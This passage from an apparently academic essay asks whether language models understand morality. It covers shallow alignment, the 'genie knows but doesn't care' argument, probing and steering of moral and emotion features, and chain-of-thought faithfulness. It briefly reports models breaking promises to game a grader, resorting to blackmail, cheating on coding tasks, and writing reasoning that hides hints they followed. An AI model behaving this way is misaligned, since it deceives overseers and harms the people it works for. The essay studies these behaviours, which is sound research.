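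Pattison and colleagues did not give the requests to people. Human officials also enforce rules they should question, as the Dutch benefits scandal showed. But Lazar found people on internet forums asking strangers for this kind of help, and he would like to know how often they get it.

### Whether models can deliberate about conflicting norms

Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, argues that present training gives models habits but not the ability to decide between conflicting norms. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. A user can make these norms conflict by telling a sympathetic story, such as one about a student who will lose a debating competition unless someone writes her a one-sided and hateful speech. Models often complied when told such stories.

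One explanation is that the models didn't see through the story. Millière replies that models can usually recognise an implausible story when asked about it. The student might also be telling the truth, and helping her would still conflict with not producing hateful material. He concludes that the models had the knowledge they needed but failed to weigh it. Training had strengthened several separate habits, and the wording of the request determined which one they followed.

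People also have habits, but Millière thinks they can notice a conflict and override their first reaction. In an example from the philosopher W. D. Ross, someone who must break a promise to prevent a serious accident can work out that preventing the accident matters more. Psychologists describe such thinking as slow and deliberate, unlike quick intuition. Millière accepts that people don't always think this way and that tricksters sometimes exploit this.

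His argument is about existing training methods, so it supports at most the modest structural claim. The obvious way to test it is with models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Millière judged in 2025 that such models had not solved the problem and might have new weaknesses. In 2026 tests, reasoning made GPT-5.4 considerably more coherent on the ladders of outcomes but hardly changed how often it helped against defective rules (9.7% with reasoning and 9.9% without). If the model had refused for lack of deliberation, reasoning should have made more difference. It may have deliberated and then followed its developer's policy, or it may have used the reasoning to justify a refusal that its training had already made almost certain.

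The case of the elderly customer separates habit from deliberation better. Claude Sonnet recommended the upgrade less often as the price rose, as if it were weighing its instructions against the harm to her, but a new wording reversed its decisions, as Millière would predict. Newer models seem to show some habit and some deliberation. Experimenters could measure how much of each by varying the harm in a request separately from how touching the story is. If a model deliberates well, its decisions should change with the harm but not with how touching the story is.

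Successfully deceiving a model does not always prove that it cannot deliberate. A thoughtful person who gives money to a swindler has often weighed the reasons properly but been wrong about the facts. Millière's best cases are therefore those in which the model's answer would be wrong even if the story it was told were true.

### Knowing what is right without caring

Models that discuss a rule's injustice and then enforce it resemble a machine that people worried about long before language models. *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*, a 2013 essay by Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, responds to the argument that a superintelligent machine would be safe because it would understand what its makers really wanted. Bensinger agreed that it would understand. But its makers have to give it goals before it becomes that intelligent,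 and if they choose the wrong ones, learning what they meant gives the machine no reason to change its goals. Such a machine would be an amoralist, and an internalist would deny that it sincerely judged anything to be wrong.

Bensinger's argument sometimes appears alongside structural claims, but it does not support the view that optimised systems cannot understand ethics, because he assumes that the machine understands human values very well and worries instead about practical competence.

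Ten years later Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, began a long exchange on the forum LessWrong about what GPT-4 had shown. He argued that Bensinger's colleagues had expected it to be extremely hard to express human values in a form developers could use. GPT-4, he said, could already tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people, and anybody could ask it to. Barnett thought this made a large part of the problem look easier than they had expected, though he did not claim that a system able to identify good outcomes would pursue them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute, replied that he had always expected a capable AI to know what people value. He thought the difficult part was making those values the AI's goals, and that a model's ability to predict moral judgements was no evidence of progress on that.

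Yudkowsky's distinction is sound, and the experiments support it. The late version of o3 presumably knew what a promise was, but it broke its promises whenever it believed the grader would reward this. Experiments also show that developers can change what a model does with its knowledge. Anthropic's training on examples with ethical reasons made an older Claude model much less likely to resort to blackmail, though the model almost certainly knew already that blackmail is wrong. If caring means only a reliable disposition to act on one's judgements, optimisation can strengthen it. Nobody has shown that the disposition would hold in a much more capable system or in situations very unlike the training examples, where Bensinger expected problems.

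People often know what is right without caring enough to do it. In a survey of American professors, the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust found that ethicists were much more likely than professors outside philosophy to say that eating meat is wrong, but not clearly less likely to have eaten it at their last evening meal. Few would conclude that the ethicists don't understand their own arguments, so a similar gap between a model's stated views and its conduct does not show that it lacks understanding either.

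Barnett's point matters in practice because developers can use one model's moral judgements to train another. The tests of consistency suggest a limit to this method. A model trained this way tends to learn whatever the judging model overrates. If the judging model's ratings depend heavily on how an act is described, the new model may learn to describe bad acts favourably instead of avoiding them.

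## What can be learned from a model's internal workings

Two systems can condemn the husband in the trust-fund letter for different reasons, one because of the choices the doctor never had and the other because of the word "secret". Testers can use new cases to tell the two apart only if they guess the shortcut in advance. With a language model, researchers can also record every number the network calculates, change some of them and run the same case again, which nobody can do with a person's brain.

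### Reading a feature and changing it

A language model processes text in a series of stages called layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, or activations, for every token. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to read some property from these numbers. To find out whether a model represents acts as harmful, researchers would:

1. collect a few hundred descriptions of acts and label each one harmful or harmless
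2. run the descriptions through the model and save the activations at one layer
3. fit a set of weights that gives harmful acts a positive score and harmless acts a negative one
4. check the weights on descriptions that played no part in the fitting

The score is $w \cdot x + b$, where $x$ is the list of activations, $w$ the list of weights and $b$ a constant. In a toy model with two activations, let $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = -1$. A harmful act with activations $(2, 1)$ scores $4 - 1 - 1 = 2$, and a harmless one with activations $(0, 1)$ scores $-2$. The weights define a direction, and activations further along it are scored as more harmful.

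A probe that passes the fourth step shows that the information is in the network, but the model may not use it. Similarly, a program could work out every patient's star sign from the dates of birth in a hospital's files, even though doctors don't use star signs to choose treatments. The probe may also have learned something that merely accompanied harm in the examples, such as violent vocabulary.

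A causal intervention tests whether the model uses the feature. Researchers run the model on a case and, at one layer, either add the direction to the activations or remove it. They then run the remaining layers and compare the answer with the original. If the model relies on the feature, its answer should change as expected for that feature, and its answers to unrelated questions should stay the same.

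*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes the best-known example, which involves the board game Othello. Researchers trained a small language model only on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Using probes, they could still tell from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was empty or held a disc, and whose disc it was. They then changed the activations as if a disc had flipped, and the model suggested moves that were legal only on the altered board. So it was using its record of the board to choose moves.

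Interventions can mislead too, especially strong ones. Anthropic's researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet and set it to ten times its normal maximum, and the model then said it was the bridge. This shows what the feature can do at that strength, but removing a feature often gives better evidence of what it ordinarily does.

Moral features can be easy to detect in a model even when changing them has little effect on its reasoning. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had models reason about moral cases in four steps. The dominant ethical theory changed from one step to the next more than half the time. Probes of the activations in two models with public weights could estimate the mix of theories at each step better than a guess based on the step's number. But the researchers estimated that changing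 those activations could reduce the switching by at most 9%.

### Moral categories in fourteen models

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for the five categories of moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They studied seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, each both after pre-training alone and after further training as an assistant.

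To locate a category such as care, the researchers averaged a model's activations over about 200 short scenarios about it, then subtracted the average for scenarios about either the other categories or mere breaches of convention. They tested the resulting directions on Reddit posts that people had already labelled by category. In all seven pre-trained models, each of the five directions separated the relevant posts from a baseline of conventions, though sometimes only slightly. The researchers report that every direction would rank a random pair of posts correctly more than 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Further training did not create these categories but changed them, making care more distinct in one Llama model and all five categories less distinct in a Qwen model.

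The researchers then added each direction to the activations while the models answered a psychological questionnaire about moral values. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and category, agreement with that category's statements rose roughly in proportion to the amount added, and fell when they subtracted it. They also used sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks that break activations down into more specific features. In one Llama model, the features for care included physical suffering and emotional distress. Adding ten such features usually moved the answers at least as much as adding the whole direction.

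Yu and colleagues see this as evidence that models have a structured grasp of morality and do not merely mimic moral language. The results do suggest that there is something organised behind the words. However, a direction that picks out posts about loyalty may represent a topic, such as families, teams and armies. Adding it could make a model rate statements about loyalty as more important without helping it to tell a loyal act from a disloyal one, or to identify when loyalty is a bad reason. A better test would keep the topic fixed, for example by comparing a soldier who covers for a friend who was late for duty with one who covers for a friend who shot a prisoner.

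Features for moral goodness may also be mixed up with those for other kinds of goodness. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, wrote 17 sentences about acts ranging from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer medicine, and made versions of each with more and more grammatical errors. People's ratings of grammar were almost unrelated to the morality of the act. But on a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B rated the grammar of two perfectly grammatical sentences at −3.77 for one about abandoning one's children and 9.29 for one about paying for clean water.

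When Cho and colleagues reversed the moral direction in this model's activations, its grammar ratings and its estimates of what objects cost became more accurate. The moral information had therefore been interfering with both. Morality did not affect large commercial models' grammar ratings in this way, although it did affect some of these models' price estimates. Bad grammar hardly affected any model's moral ratings.

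### Emotion concepts in Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic applied similar methods to emotions in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (April 2026). They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, such as "desperate" or "calm", without using the emotion word. They averaged the model's activations on each emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. The resulting directions responded to situations as well as to emotional language. For example, the direction for fear was active when a user wrote that someone was breaking into their flat and their phone was almost dead.

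The directions also influenced what the model chose. Sofroniew and colleagues asked it to choose between activities, two at a time, from a list of 64, and gave each activity an Elo score, as in chess rankings. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Adding the "blissful" direction while the model read about an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a 212-point rise would mean that the model chose an activity 77% of the time in a pairing where it had chosen it half the time. Adding "desperate" made the model more likely to resort to blackmail or to cheat on programming tasks, while adding "calm" made it less likely.

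The researchers call these patterns functional emotions, but say the patterns do not imply that the model feels anything, and that their work does not address whether an AI system could. They also describe several differences from human emotion. Claude has no body, and the same directions respond to the feelings of the user, a fictional character and Claude itself. The directions also seem to follow whichever emotion matters for the next few words, whereas someone who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) finds that emotions in animals reorganise attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, while Claude's representations change its output without doing this.

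This evidence would not satisfy Véliz, who thinks that understanding harm requires having felt pain. It gives some support to sentimentalists who care about what emotions do, but choosing an activity is not the same as judging it right. Researchers could test whether the two are connected by removing the direction for compassion and checking whether the model still identifies a victim nobody mentions.

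### Whether written reasoning reflects the process

The reasoning that many models write before they answer is much easier to study than their activations. Its value as evidence depends on its faithfulness, which *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) defines as how far the written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) says that written reasoning can be unfaithful by including reasons that played no part in the answer or by leaving out something that did.

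Models do both. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers included a hint about the answer in the question. The models often followed the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. Suppose someone adds to the trust-fund letter that a professor of ethics saw nothing wrong with the secret. A model might switch to defending the husband and write a paragraph about privacy that doesn't mention the professor. Researchers have also found models that kept writing reasons long after they had settled on an answer.

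Other experiments show that a model's written reasoning can affect its answer. According to the same review, the reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right, as in a long calculation. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) tested a fact-checking model that drafts its whole answer at once and then refines it. When the researchers forced the model to start from a wrong verdict, it still wrote a justification for the correct one in 44% of cases. When they supplied the justification instead, the model's verdict depended strongly on the justification's quality. Without such interference, however, the model usually settled on a verdict in the first few steps, before it had written most of its reasons.

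This complicates tests of ethical understanding, because models can answer most short dilemmas without writing anything first. The reasons they give for easy verdicts are therefore the least likely to have produced those verdicts. A good explanation is still evidence that a model has one of Hills's abilities, but it does not show that the model reached its verdict for the reason it gives.

People also invent reasons for what they have already decided, as Haidt's subjects did. But researchers can check a model more directly. They could delete the sentence about the doctor's working hours from its reasoning, or replace it with one about the colour of the couple's car, and let the model continue. If neither change alters the verdict, the original sentence probably did little to produce it.

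### From representation to understanding

If researchers found a representation of wrongness that worked across many kinds of case, changed the model's verdicts when they altered it, and depended on the right reasons, whether this amounted to understanding would be a philosophical question. Beckmann and Queloz take understanding something to mean grasping how its parts are connected, and they distinguish three levels at which a model might do this. A model has conceptual understanding if it connects different descriptions of the same thing, such as the many ways of referring to the Golden Gate Bridge. It understands the state of the world if it keeps track of facts and how they change, as the Othello model does with its board. It has principled understanding if it replaces memorised facts with a rule that generates them.

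Their main example of principled understanding is a small network that learned to add numbers on a loop of 113, where 55 + 71 makes 13 because counting starts again at zero after 112. At first it memorised the sums in its training data and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers who examined the network's internal workings found that it had learned to treat each number as an angle and to add by rotating around a circle. Nobody had programmed this method into the network, and the training had rewarded only correct answers and small weights.

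In ethics, the corresponding levels might be recognising deception in many forms, tracking what the doctor knows at each point in the story, and using that to work out why the secret was wrong. The directions Yu and colleagues found belong at the first level. Neither they nor Huang's group identified a circuit for moral judgement comparable to the one for addition. If Queloz is right that ethics is less systematic than other subjects, there may be no compact rule for a network to find. It could still learn many smaller connections, such as the one between the trust fund and the hidden job loss.

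A model that used such connections to get from reasons to verdicts in new cases would have most of what Hills asks for. The fact that the connections consisted of numbers would alone be a poor reason to deny that the model understood, since a person's consist of brain cells. Véliz could still object that the model feels nothing, but that objection does not depend on what researchers find inside it.

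Beckmann and Queloz point out that language models use many mechanisms at once, some sophisticated and others crude, and are worse than people at overriding the crude ones. For example, researchers found a circuit that correctly judges whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but other mechanisms often overrode it when the premises sounded absurd. A model might similarly contain a good mechanism for judging deceit and a crude one that reacts to the word "secret". That would be a reason not to rely on the model, but the model would still have the good mechanism. Understanding comes in degrees, and people who understand fairness well can also react to loaded words.

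Another objection, from Sarma, is that a system can represent a norm without being governed by it. A burglar may know the law of trespass and use that knowledge to choose houses where the police are unlikely to catch him. His representation of the law is accurate, general and causally active, but it helps him break the law. Likewise, a model could use an accurate representation of wrongness to hide what it was doing.

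Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for saying that something inside a model works like a belief. It should be accurate, fit with the model's other representations, work the same way across subjects, and guide what the model does. The burglar example shows that the last standard needs more detail in ethics. Researchers would have to check two things: that a stronger representation of an act's wrongness makes a model less likely to do the act, even when it would bring a reward, and that it makes the model more likely to call the act wrong. A model that passed only the second check could have analytical competence without practical competence. Sarma would not accept even passing the first check as proof, but it would distinguish the model from the burglar.

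### Separating wrongness from disapproval

A representation that seems to track wrongness might instead track what people disapprove of. The two coincide in most text, so an ordinary probe cannot distinguish them.

Researchers studying truth have already encountered this problem. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) warns that a probe for truth may pick up how commonly people believe a sentence. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight existing probes on cases where truth was separated from features that usually accompany it. In one set, the model was told to put its answer in square brackets, but the correct answer to 7 + 6 appeared in round brackets and a wrong answer appeared in square ones. In another, the model played a character who privately believed something false. Every existing probe failed at least one of the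 three tests of this kind. A new probe, whose training examples included answers that conflicted with instructions, passed all three.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) compared falsehoods that historical figures believed with falsehoods they would have rejected. They trained a large Llama model to speak as people such as Darwin, who thought that light travels through an invisible ether. They then used a probe that scores the average false statement at 0 and the average true one at 1. Training raised the score of the old beliefs by only 0.05, so the model could state them without coming to represent them as true. But their final score was 0.43, which implies that they scored about 0.38 before training, far above other falsehoods. The probe may partly measure whether anyone has believed a statement, or old scientific errors may be more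 plausible than most falsehoods.

The same approach could work for ethics. Researchers would need many cases of four kinds:

| Case | Is it wrong? | Do the people around disapprove? |
|---|---|---|
| A man robs a traveller at gunpoint | Yes | Yes |
| A man in Huck Finn's town hands a runaway back to his owner | Yes | No |
| A man in the same town hides a runaway from the hunters | No | Yes |
| A man returns a purse he found in the road | No | No |

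Researchers would fit one probe to wrongness and another to disapproval, using equal numbers of cases for each combination of the two so that neither property predicts the other, and test both probes on topics absent from those cases. Then they would remove the direction each probe found, one at a time, and ask the model whether the act is wrong and whether the townspeople would condemn it. If removing the wrongness direction damages only the first answer and removing the disapproval direction damages only the second, the model represents the two separately and bases its verdict on wrongness. If removing the disapproval direction damages both answers, the model's moral verdicts probably depend on what people think.

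The cases would also have to separate wrongness from refusal, because developers train assistants to refuse many harmful requests. They could include wrongs that models discuss freely, such as breaking a promise to a friend, and harmless requests that models tend to refuse, such as help getting around an absurd rule.

Suitable cases are hard to choose. Nearly everyone alive today condemns slavery, and so does most of the text that models learn from. A model could therefore pass the test by tracking what people disapprove of now instead of what Huck's neighbours disapproved of. To rule this out, researchers would need acts that most people today judge wrongly. But they would have to know which acts these are, and many people would say the researchers were mistaken about any example they chose.

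One way round this is to use cases where people are mistaken about the facts. Suppose a whole village condemns a nurse for poisoning a patient, but the reader knows that she gave him the right medicine. The reader can see that the village is wrong without relying on a controversial moral view. But a model might still pass such a test by predicting what a well-informed reader would think of her.

A more ambitious experiment would train a model only on text from a time and place where almost everyone accepted slavery, excluding anything written by the few who objected. Researchers would find the model's internal direction for wrongness using acts that the society did condemn, such as robbery and kidnapping, and then test whether the model represented slavery as wrong too. If it did, the model would have learned what slavery has in common with those acts, even though the people who wrote the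 text had not recognized it. If it did not, the model might have learned only its society's opinions, or the text might have said too little about slaves' lives for anyone to learn from it that slavery was wrong.

Even this could not separate wrongness from every kind of disapproval. Some sentimentalists think acts are wrong because of how people would feel about them if they knew the facts. If they are right, wrongness and this informed disapproval never differ, and an experiment can show at most whether a model tracks informed disapproval or only the disapproval people express.
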